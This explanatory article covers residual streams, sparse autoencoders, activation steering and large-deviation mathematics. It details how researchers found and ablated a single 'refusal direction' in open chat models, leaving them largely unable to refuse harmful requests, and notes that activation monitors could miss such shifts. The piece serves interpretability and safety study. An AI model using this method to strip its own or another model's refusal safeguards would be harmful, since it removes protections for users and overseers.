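# Single activation directions and clamped features that switch harmful behavior on or off

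## What activation directions and sparse-autoencoder features are

Before a large language model produces its next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Activation directions and sparse-autoencoder features are two ways of finding meaningful information in those numbers, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the text mentions a particular bridge. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction or feature is present, or change its strength while the model runs.

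Two experiments from 2024 show that changing a single direction or feature can substantially alter a model's behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a direction in each whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held one learned feature of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a later public demonstration, described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model brought up the bridge in its replies to most queries.

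In both experiments, a researcher switched harmful behavior on or off by changing the model's activations. Models also sometimes give harmful replies when nobody has changed their activations, and the experiments don't show that a single quantity inside the model causes those replies. Investigating whether one does requires some definitions, most of them about how a model adds activations together.

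### The residual stream, logits and directions

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. That vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output to the total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the last vector as a plain sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

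$$x = e + \sum_{l} a_l + \sum_{l} m_l$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_l$ the attention output of layer $l$ and $m_l$ its MLP output.

To get from this vector to a next token, the model compares it with a learned vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product (multiply matching entries, then add), and the result is that token's logit, or score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

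$$z_w = x \cdot u_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

(The $e$ here is the number 2.718..., not the embedding.)

Real residual streams have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues, but the arithmetic is the same in a made-up model with three. Suppose the embedding is (0.5, 0, 1), the attention output is (2, 0.5, 1) and the MLP output is (−0.5, 0.5, 2). The final vector is their sum, (2, 1, 4). The vocabulary has two tokens, "Sorry" with the vector (1, 1, 0) and "Sure" with (0, 0, 0.5). "Sorry" gets a logit of 3 and "Sure" gets 2, so the model begins its reply with "Sorry" 73% of the time.

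Because the logit comes from a sum, we can split it into contributions from each part. Of the 3 points for "Sorry", the embedding contributes 0.5, attention 2.5 and the MLP 0. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure under its usual name, direct logit attribution. It is the simplest kind of attribution, which means estimating how much each component contributed to a particular output.

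Transformers rescale the vector before computing logits, a step called layer normalization, so the size of one contribution depends somewhat on all the others. Elhage and colleagues set this aside to simplify their mathematics. A more serious complication is that the contributions add but are not independent, because each layer computes its output from the total so far. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector $v$ halfway up the stack does not simply add $v$ to the final vector. Every later layer now receives a different input and, since its operations are nonlinear, adds something different. The sum therefore describes a completed run exactly but is a poor guide to what would happen if one term changed.

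The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. This is one reason researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector of length one, and the projection of an activation on it is their dot product, which measures how strongly that direction is present. For example, if $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection of (2, 1, 4) on it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2. The projection is also the sum of each component's contribution, here 0.3 from the embedding, 1.6 from attention, and 0.1 from the MLP.

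Activations can be projected onto any vector of length one, but most such vectors probably mean nothing to a human reader. The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that some directions correspond to concepts, and researchers have to show this case by case. Arditi and colleagues found candidate refusal directions by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then kept whichever candidate had the desired effect on behavior.

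### Sparse autoencoders

Subtracting averages requires knowing in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions without anyone having to name them first. Templeton and colleagues start from the idea that a model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If only a few of those concepts are present at any one token, it should be possible to work out which.

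An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Its encoder gives each feature $i$ an activation level, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The training loss, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write for directions held at length one, has two terms:

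$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term penalizes bad reconstructions. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activation, so training pushes most features to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

An SAE for the three-dimensional model might have four features, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, −1, 0). For simplicity, the encoder projects the vector onto each direction, and all biases are zero. The projections of (2, 1, 4) are 2, 4, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into activations of 2, 4, 0 and 0. Decoding gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 4). The reconstruction error is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has a squared length of 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 1.6.

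Training can lower that loss by making feature activations too small. If the encoder outputs 1.95 for the leading feature instead of 2, the squared error grows by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so the total loss drops. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this bias shrinkage and largely remove it by computing which features are on separately from how strong they are. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations, as in the SAE primer of *Position* (2025).

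Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 features were active at a given token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features could be missing up to 35% of it.

Researchers sometimes call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter." Estimates of its size vary, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the published figures measure different things and can't be compared directly. A high explained-variance score can also mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of activation variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along one dominant direction. The SAEs reconstruct this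 direction almost perfectly and leave 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on artificial data built from known features. One SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but nobody knows the true features there to check against.

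The error term is particularly important to consider when studying rare behavior. The sparsity penalty favors descriptions with few active features. If a harmful reply came from hundreds of tiny shifts, an SAE might well leave many of them in the error and show a handful of large features, making the reply look more like the result of a single cause than it was.

### Steering, ablation and clamping

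With a direction or a feature in hand, a researcher can edit the activation $x$ in three main ways. Steering adds a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of a direction. Ablation subtracts whatever amount of the direction is present. Clamping forces a feature to a chosen value $c$:

$$\text{steering:}\quad x' = x + \alpha\,\hat r$$

$$\text{ablation:}\quad x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

$$\text{clamping:}\quad x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

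*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) writes the steering and ablation rules in one notation. The clamping formula is a compact version of what Templeton and colleagues did. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, which is the part the SAE failed to capture. They then changed one feature in the reconstruction and added the error back unchanged.

The table shows each edit applied to the running example, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) as both the direction and the clamped feature. It also includes (0, 0, 4), which has no component along that direction.

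| Edit | Result for (2, 1, 4) | Result for (0, 0, 4) | Projection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 4) | 2 and 0 |
| Steering, α = 5 | (5, 5, 4) | (3, 4, 4) | 7 and 5 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 4) | (0, 0, 4) | 0 and 0 |
| Clamping, c = 10 | (6.8, 7.4, 4) | (6, 8, 4) | 10 and 10 |

Steering moves both vectors by the same amount, so the difference between them is preserved. Clamping sets both projections to 10 and ablation sets both to zero, so each removes that difference. The clamped value matches the projection here because of the toy encoder, but in a real SAE a feature's activation level and the projection on its direction may differ.

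Applying ablation to the final vector (2, 1, 4) cuts the logit for "Sorry" from 3 to 0.2 and leaves "Sure" at 2, so the chance of "Sorry" drops from 73% to 14%. In real experiments, researchers usually intervene at earlier layers so that the remaining layers also respond to the edit. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and token position, but added their refusal direction at only one layer.

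Ablation can only remove what is already there, while steering and clamping can push a value well past its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs with no intervention. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting effects typically required clamping a feature outside the range they had observed in the SAE's training text. Such an experiment may put the model in a state it would never reach without intervention.

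### Refusal training and rare harmful outputs

After its initial training on text, a model continues whatever it receives, including harmful requests. Developers then train it further to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues studied models that had received one of two broad kinds of this further training. The developers of the Qwen and Yi chat models used fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies. The developers of Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 used preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

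Either way, the training changes probabilities. In the toy model, it would widen the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" whenever the request is harmful. It does not seem to erase the model's ability to produce harmful answers, since Arditi and colleagues got them back by removing one direction, without retraining the model.

Refusal training works quite well on plain requests, which make no attempt to trick the model. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues report that three Llama-2 models complied with between 0.0% and 0.5% of plain requests and three Qwen models with between 7.0% and 9.5%. But a few hundred test requests are too few to distinguish a model that never complies from one that complies once in ten thousand tries, and the difference is large for a system with millions of users.

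Some rare failures happen without any unusual internal state, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the logit for "Sorry" is 7 points higher than the logit for "Sure", a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will still open with "Sure" about once in 1,100 replies, and the tokens after it will build on that opening. Other failures happen because something in the input has narrowed or reversed that gap. In those cases the activations differed from their usual values, and one can check which parts of the sum changed.

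When a model produces a harmful output without intervention, one component could be behaving very unusually, many could be slightly off, or a single cause could have shifted many components. Suppose the toy model's projection on its refusal direction is usually 2 when it reads a harmful request, but this time it is 0.2 and the model complies. Attention might have contributed −0.2 instead of its usual 1.6, while everything else behaved normally. In a realistic model with a hundred components, each might have contributed 0.018 less than usual, a change too small to notice in any one of them. Or an early layer might have represented the request as harmless, causing every later layer to contribute less than usual. These last two cases could produce the same list of a hundred small shortfalls, even though the last has a single upstream cause.

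## When a rare large sum comes from one term and when from many

A projection or a logit is a sum of contributions, and mathematicians have worked out in some detail how a sum of random terms becomes unusually large. An unusually small sum, like the toy model's 0.2, is the same problem with the signs reversed. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (Kerriou and Mörters, 2022) describes two basic patterns. The first is collaboration, in which every term contributes a little extra, and the second is a single big jump, in which one term supplies the whole excess while the others behave as usual.

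Whether a rare large sum comes from one term or from many depends mainly on the tail of each term's distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a value falls as the value grows. Most of the theorems assume independent terms. A network's components aren't independent, but the independent case makes it easiest to see why the two patterns differ.

### Light tails and collaboration

Take $n$ independent terms with the same distribution and call their sum $S_n$. A term $X$ has a light tail if the average of $e^{kX}$ is finite for some positive $k$, so that large values become rare at least exponentially fast. For such terms, Cramér's theorem estimates the chance that the terms average more than some value $a$ above their mean:

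$$P(S_n \ge na) \approx e^{-nI(a)}, \qquad I(a) = \max_k \{\, ka - \ln E[e^{kX}] \,\}$$

Here $E$ means the average over the distribution, and $I$ is the rate function, which measures how much each term lowers the log-probability of the rare event. It is zero when $a$ equals the mean and grows as $a$ moves away. The estimate gets the exponent right but leaves out factors that change more slowly with $n$. It can be accurate even with quite few terms. In *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums*, Smith (2025) found very good agreement between the estimate and exact calculations for sums of 31 light-tailed terms.

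For standard normal terms, which have mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $e^{kX}$ is $e^{k^2/2}$. The maximum is at $k = a$, so $I(a) = a^2/2$. Suppose 100 of these terms add up to more than 50. Their average is above 0.5, so the exponent is 100 × 0.125 = 12.5 and Cramér's estimate is about 4 in a million. We can check this because the sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of 10. A total above 50 is therefore a 5-sigma event, with a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. The estimate is 13 times too high because of the missing factor, which is a modest error for a probability this small.

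The theory also describes the individual terms when the rare event happens. Under a result called the Gibbs conditioning principle, each term behaves as if it came from a tilted version of its original distribution. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives the tilted density, which for an original density $p$ is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{kx}\, p(x)}{E[e^{kX}]}$$

with $k$ set so that the new mean is $a$. Multiplying by $e^{kx}$ makes large values more likely and small ones less likely. Of all the distributions with a mean of at least $a$, this one is the closest to the original, as measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). The terms therefore change as little as they can while still producing the large sum.

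The terms need not all have the same distribution. In *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, Cator and Ferrari (2025) prove a version for whole-number terms with different distributions, if each is log-concave (the logarithm of its probabilities curves downward) and a technical condition holds. They illustrate the condition with normally distributed terms, whose total variance must grow without limit as terms are added. Otherwise, the first few terms keep a fixed share of the variability and the principle fails for them.

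Cator and Ferrari also point out that tilting a normal distribution moves its mean without changing its variance. So in the 5-sigma event, each of the 100 terms has shifted up by about 0.5, or half a standard deviation, which would be very hard to notice in any one term. About 31 of the 100 would still be negative. The largest would typically be around 3.0 instead of the usual 2.5, and would make up about 6% of the total.

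The probability that a normal term reaches $x$ falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Because the exponent grows with the square of $x$, a rare large sum of normal terms is much more likely to be spread across many terms than to come from one. For one term to reach 50 alone, the exponent would be −1,250, whereas 100 terms can reach 0.5 each for a combined exponent of −12.5.

### Heavy tails and the single big jump

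When the tail is heavy enough, a large sum is no longer more likely to come from several moderately large terms than from one very large term. Consider terms with a Pareto distribution, for which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-2.5}$ for any $x$ above 1. The exponent for reaching $x$ is 2.5 ln $x$, which grows very slowly. For one term to reach 50, the exponent is 9.8. Raising that term to 100 adds only 1.7, while requiring a second term to reach 50 adds another 9.8.

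The Pareto distribution belongs to a class called subexponential, which also includes lognormal distributions and some whose averages, variances and higher moments are all finite. For independent terms in this class, when $x$ is large,

$$P(S_n > x) \approx n\,P(X > x)$$

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2019) derives the right-hand side. The chance that at least one of $n$ terms exceeds $x$ is $1 - (1 - P(X > x))^n$, which is close to $n\,P(X > x)$ when the event is rare. So the sum exceeds a large $x$ about as often as its largest term does.

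Each Pareto term has a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 2.22, so the total of 100 terms has a mean of 167 and a standard deviation of 14.9. Under the normal approximation, a total 100 above its mean is a 6.7-sigma event, with a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹¹. But a single term can produce that excess by landing about 100 above its own mean. The probability of this is about 1 in 100,000 for a given term and 1 in 1,000 for any of the 100, so the normal approximation underestimates the probability of the excess by a factor of about 100 million. Two terms above 50 could also produce it, but even with 4,950 possible pairs, this is around 60 times less likely than one large term.

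Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) show in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* that when a single big jump makes the sum unusually large, the other $n-1$ terms look more and more like an ordinary independent sample. For example, the largest of 100 Pareto terms is usually around 7. In the rare event, the largest is likely to be above 100, and the second largest is around 7, where the largest would normally be.

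The same terms can collaborate in a moderately large sum and produce a single jump in a very large one. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, build on an earlier formula by Nagaev that covers both. For power-law tails like this one, where each term has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$P(S_n - n\mu > x) \approx \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right) + n\,P(X - \mu > x)$$

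where $\bar\Phi$ is the tail of the standard normal distribution. The normal part covers collaboration and the other part covers single jumps. In the Pareto example the two are equal when the excess is about 32, a little over two standard deviations. (The formula is exact only in the limit of many terms, so the figure is rough.) Beyond that point the normal part collapses and jumps soon account for nearly everything. The crossover grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n \log n}$, slightly faster than the standard deviation, so with more terms collaboration remains the usual explanation a little further out.

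Berger and colleagues prove that near the crossover, as $n$ grows, the largest term's share of the excess tends to either 0 or 1, with probabilities set by the two parts of the formula. A typical large sum is therefore due either to one big term or to many small shifts, rather than a mixture of both. If a model's failures worked like this, some could be caused by one extreme component and others by hundreds of slight shifts, and an average over all of them would not represent either kind.

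The shape of the tail also matters, though, not just its heaviness. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) considers two independent terms whose total is known to be large. If the logarithm of their density eventually curves downward, the two terms contribute about equally, and if it curves upward, one of them makes up nearly all of the total (subject to some further conditions). For purely exponential terms, every division of the total is equally likely. With density proportional to $e^{-x-\sqrt{x}}$, the tail is light and one term still makes up nearly all of the total, while with density proportional to $e^{-x+\sqrt{x}}$, the tail is heavier and the terms contribute about equally. So measuring how often a component takes large values would not be enough to predict whether a large sum comes from one term or from many.

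### Partial jumps and capped terms

Some sums combine a jump with collaboration. Smith studied terms whose density falls off as $e^{-x^\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. For a range of moderately rare sums, the pattern comes from minimizing a total price:

$$f(y) = \min_{0 \le z \le y} \left\{ z^{\alpha} + \frac{(y-z)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right\}$$

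In suitably scaled units, $y$ is the excess, $z$ is the part that one large term supplies and $y - z$ is the part that the others supply together. For small $y$ the most likely value of $z$ is 0, so the other terms supply the whole excess. At a critical value of $y$ the most likely $z$ jumps, which physicists call a condensation transition. For $\alpha = 1/2$, the largest term's share of the excess jumps from negligible to two-thirds.

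Smith also found that the leading formula is inaccurate near the transition. With 201 terms, its probabilities were wrong by several orders of magnitude, and in some cases it describes the sum well only when there are 100,000 terms or more. A language model may have only hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so this theory would probably give inaccurate probabilities for them even if every other assumption held.

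When the terms have heavy tails but can't exceed a cap, one jump may be too small to produce a rare large sum. Kerriou and Mörters prove that the sum then comes from the fewest jumps that can cover the excess, because each further jump multiplies the probability by another small factor. If the excess is 2.5 times the cap, exactly three terms become very large and the rest keep their usual average. The theorem applies in the limit of many terms, with a cap that grows with their number. With 100 Pareto terms capped at 40 above their mean, an excess of 100 would nominally need three jumps, but two could also reach it if the other 98 terms together came out far enough above their usual total.

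### Terms with a common cause

Independence matters more than any of these refinements. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, study how dependent the terms can be before the single-big-jump principle fails. In one of their examples, every term is the sum of a private part and a shared part, $X_i = \xi_i + \eta$, and both parts have power-law tails. If the private parts have the heavier tail, a large sum still comes from one term. If the shared part has the heavier tail, the principle fails because $\eta$ enters the sum $n$ times, so a fairly modest value of $\eta$ can produce a very large total while raising every term by the same amount.

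The shared influence can also act on the shape of the distribution. In another example, all the terms have tails of the form $e^{-x^\beta}$ with the same randomly drawn $\beta$. The principle holds as long as $\beta$ can't come arbitrarily close to zero. If it can, a very small $\beta$ occasionally gives every term an extremely heavy tail at once. For two such terms with $\beta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Foss and Richards's integrals imply that when one term exceeds a very high level, the other does too about 22% of the time. For independent terms, that fraction would shrink to zero as the level rises.

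Even a weak common cause can change the probabilities enormously. Return to the 100 standard normal terms, but build each one from a shared variable $C$ and private noise $\varepsilon_i$, both standard normal:

$$X_i = \sqrt{0.1}\; C + \sqrt{0.9}\; \varepsilon_i$$

Each term is still standard normal, and any two have a correlation of 0.1. But the variance of the sum rises from 100 to 1,090, because the shared part doesn't average out. The chance that the sum exceeds 50 is about 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for independent terms. With a correlation of 0.01, it would be about 1 in 5,000.

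When the correlated sum comes to 50, the terms average 0.5, just as they do in the independent case, so it is almost impossible to tell the two cases apart from the 100 values of one run. In the correlated case, though, $C$ is expected to be about 1.45, which isn't a rare value, and on average it accounts for 46 of the 50. The toy model's hundred small shortfalls are ambiguous in the same way. If many components have shifted slightly in the same direction, and the total shift would be extremely unlikely for independent components, they probably have a common cause, so that is the first explanation to try.

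One run is not enough to confirm that the terms have a common cause. If they do, they should also rise and fall together on ordinary inputs. And if a researcher can identify a candidate for $C$ and change it directly, all the terms should move.

### Counting the components of a network

In a network, the sum of interest might be a projection on the refusal direction. It might also be a logit margin, which is the difference between two tokens' logits, such as those of "Sorry" and "Sure". Either one splits into contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ from the model's components. When all the contributions are positive, two numbers summarize how concentrated they are:

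$$\text{largest share} = \frac{\max_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad \text{effective number} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

The effective number is $n$ if $n$ contributions are equal, and 1 if one contribution makes up the entire sum. In the toy model, the embedding, attention and the MLP contributed 0.3, 1.6 and 0.1 to the projection of 2. Attention has the largest share, 80%, and the effective number is 4 / 2.66, or about 1.5.

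The effective number and the largest share can understate a jump if they are computed from raw contributions. In an ordinary run, 100 Pareto terms have an effective number of about 56. When one term jumps by 100, the effective number drops to about 7, but the largest share is only 38% because the other 99 terms still add up to their usual 165, even though they contribute nothing to the excess. To explain why a sum was unusual, it is better to subtract each component's usual value on comparable inputs and look at what is left.

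After subtraction, some of the differences will be negative, and with mixed signs, neither the largest share nor the effective number can be read literally as a fraction or a count. For example, differences of 10 and −9 add up to 1, so the largest share is 1,000%. In the 5-sigma example with normal terms, the effective number is about 20, even though all 100 terms shifted equally, because their ordinary variation inflates the sum of squares.

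The answer also depends on what counts as a component, which is a more basic difficulty. Suppose 100 attention heads each write 0.3 along a direction $\hat r$, for a total projection of 30, and the logit margin depends only on that projection. Counting by head gives 100 small terms, with a largest share of 1% and an effective number of 100. Counting by direction gives one term of 30, with a largest share of 100% and an effective number of 1. Both counts are correct. The same vector can also be split along 100 perpendicular directions that are all equally inclined to $\hat r$. If it contains nothing else along them, each contributes 0.3 to the projection, so counting by direction also gives 100 small terms, even though the model hasn't changed.

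Kerriou and Mörters prove that the same thing can happen in a random network of points. Each point has arrows to all the points within some distance of it, and the distance is random with a heavy tail. The total number of arrows can be found by adding up either the arrows leaving each point or the arrows arriving at each point. When the total is unusually large, a few points have an enormous number of arrows leaving them, but no point has more than a tiny fraction of the total arriving at it. The same large total is therefore a case of the fewest big jumps when counted by departures and of collaboration when counted by arrivals. Their model gives a good reason to prefer departures, since the random distances are independent and determine everything else, but nobody has a comparable list of independent causes for a language model.

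In any single unusual run, the activation differs from its usual average by a vector, so a search done afterwards can always find one direction that accounts for the whole change. It means much more if a direction chosen beforehand works on many inputs, as the refusal directions of Arditi and colleagues do. Even then, ablating $\hat r$ removes the full 30 whether one head wrote it, 100 heads independently wrote 0.3 each, or an early signal caused all 100 to write it. Ablation therefore shows that later computation depends on the projection, but not how the projection got its value.

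The theorems also rest on assumptions that a real network breaks, most clearly independence. With fixed weights, the randomness in a model's activations comes from the prompt and the sampling of earlier tokens, and all the components process the same text. Many components are therefore likely to be weakly correlated, and in the normal example a correlation of 0.01 was enough to make a large sum about 700 times more likely.

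Additivity also fails, because changing one term changes the later ones. If one early head writes an extra 0.3 along $\hat r$ and this causes ten later heads to write 0.3 each, the final sum contains eleven equal contributions, ten of which would not have occurred without the first. Layer normalization also limits how much a component can raise a logit, however large its output, so capped terms are probably a closer analogy for a network than unlimited Pareto terms.

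The theorems assume a fixed list of terms, but researchers can choose different lists. The terms can be whole layers, attention heads, or each head's output broken down by the token it read from, and SAEs with larger dictionaries may split one feature into several. Dividing each of the 100 heads into two equal parts doubles the effective number to 200. An effective number is therefore meaningful only alongside the list it was computed from, and comparisons between harmful and ordinary outputs need to use the same list.

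## Experiments that remove or add one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues manipulated the projection of each model's activations on its refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They set the projection to zero on harmful requests to see whether the models would stop refusing, and raised it on harmless requests to see whether they would start.

### How the experiment found a direction

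For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from existing safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last few token positions before the reply. These positions hold the fixed text that a chat format inserts after the user's request, so the model has read the whole request but hasn't started to answer. At each layer $l$ and position $i$ they subtracted one average from the other:

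$$r_i^{(l)} = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\big(x_i^{(l)}\big) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\big(x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The length of this vector is the average gap between the two kinds of request at that point.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and at least five such positions, which makes at least 160 candidates. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 instructions of each kind and a quick measure of refusal. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal, the measure is

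$$\text{refusal metric} = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is zero when $P$ is 50%. They picked the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to bring the average above zero on harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the next-token probabilities on those requests nearly unchanged. It also couldn't come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do no more than raise the score of a particular opening word.

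Some models passed by a wider margin than others. After the direction was added, the average metric on harmless requests was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 99.95%, and 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, or about 53%.

### What changed when the direction was absent or added

The main test used 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers gave each reply a refusal score and a safety score. The refusal score recorded whether the reply contained any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The safety score recorded whether Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified the reply as safe or unsafe. A reply can be safe without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction ablated explained that the Earth is round.

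Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the replies after ablation were therefore classified as safe without containing a refusal phrase.

In the opposite test, the researchers added the full vector $r$ to the activations on 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally lists benefits such as flexibility and reduced back pain. With the vector added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, calling the request illegal and unethical.

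Ablating the refusal direction might stop a model from refusing by damaging it in general, so Arditi and colleagues used a mathematically equivalent edit and ran standard benchmarks on the edited models. Apart from one benchmark, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were indistinguishable from noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

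By contrast, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B normally disputes the premise, but with the direction ablated it suggested reasons for a cover-up. The researchers point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The direction may therefore also help a model challenge a question without refusing it.

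### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal because removing it stops most refusals and adding it usually causes the model to refuse. These findings are weaker than the logical meaning of the phrase, which is that a model refuses if and only if the direction is present. They also depend on how the researchers chose the vector and where they applied it.

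Arditi and colleagues chose the vector because it worked on 32 validation items. It also worked on new test requests, so its success wasn't specific to those items, but this shows only that at least one direction has these effects. They call their work an existence proof and don't claim to have found the best direction. Later research, summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found entire families of directions that can control refusal.

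Whether a model needs the direction to refuse can also depend on its system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. With the direction ablated, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4% when it had the default one. In Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference. So at least some models can still refuse without the direction if their system prompt tells them to avoid harmful content.

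The ablation also covers the whole model. In Llama-3 8B, it removes the direction from the residual stream twice in each of the 32 layers, at every token position, so no component can restore it later. This shows that refusal depends on the direction somewhere in the model, but not at which layers or tokens. When a model fails to refuse without intervention, its projection onto the direction may be low at only a few of those places, and we can't tell from this experiment whether that would be enough to prevent refusal.

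Addition changes activations at only one layer, but the change is large. At the position where the researchers measured $r$, adding it moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. They also added the same vector at every other token position, where the usual gap may be much smaller. Any sufficiently large change might disrupt a model, so a useful control is to add a random vector of the same length. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that one apparent effect of steering along a harm direction did not reproduce when the researchers compared it with a random vector of matched length.

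Even a direction that passes this control is enough to cause refusal only in a model that has learned to respond to it. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding base models, which have had no refusal training and don't refuse. Harmful requests activated the directions about as strongly there as in the chat models. Refusal training therefore seems to have taught the models to refuse in response to a signal they already had.

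That signal may represent harm or danger rather than refusal, as the researchers acknowledge. Harmful requests are also the ones that chat models refuse, so a difference of means can't separate the two concepts. They seem to be separate in some newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

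### Refusal as a guard

The refusal component is normally large when a request is harmful, and it helps prevent the model from complying. Ablation produces harmful replies by removing that component, so these results are not evidence that one extreme component can make a model produce harmful outputs.

In the toy model, ablation made "Sure" the more likely opening only by lowering the logit for "Sorry", without increasing any term that favors compliance. Adding the direction does make a term larger than usual, but it causes unnecessary refusals.

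This matters when searching for the cause of a rare failure. Suppose a model's projection on the refusal direction averages 2 on harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and is usually near 0 on harmless ones. A projection of 0.2 on a harmful request would be six standard deviations below the mean for harmful requests, but ordinary across all the requests the model receives. A monitor that flagged unusually large activations would miss it, and so would one that flagged unusual values without accounting for the request.

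Removing the refusal direction lowers the projection onto it in one large step from its usual value on harmful requests. The harm this can cause is limited. Even if the projection falls to zero, the model loses only what the direction normally contributes, and a system prompt or another part of the model may still favor refusal. Any harmful content also has to come from the rest of the model, because removing the direction only stops it from blocking that content.

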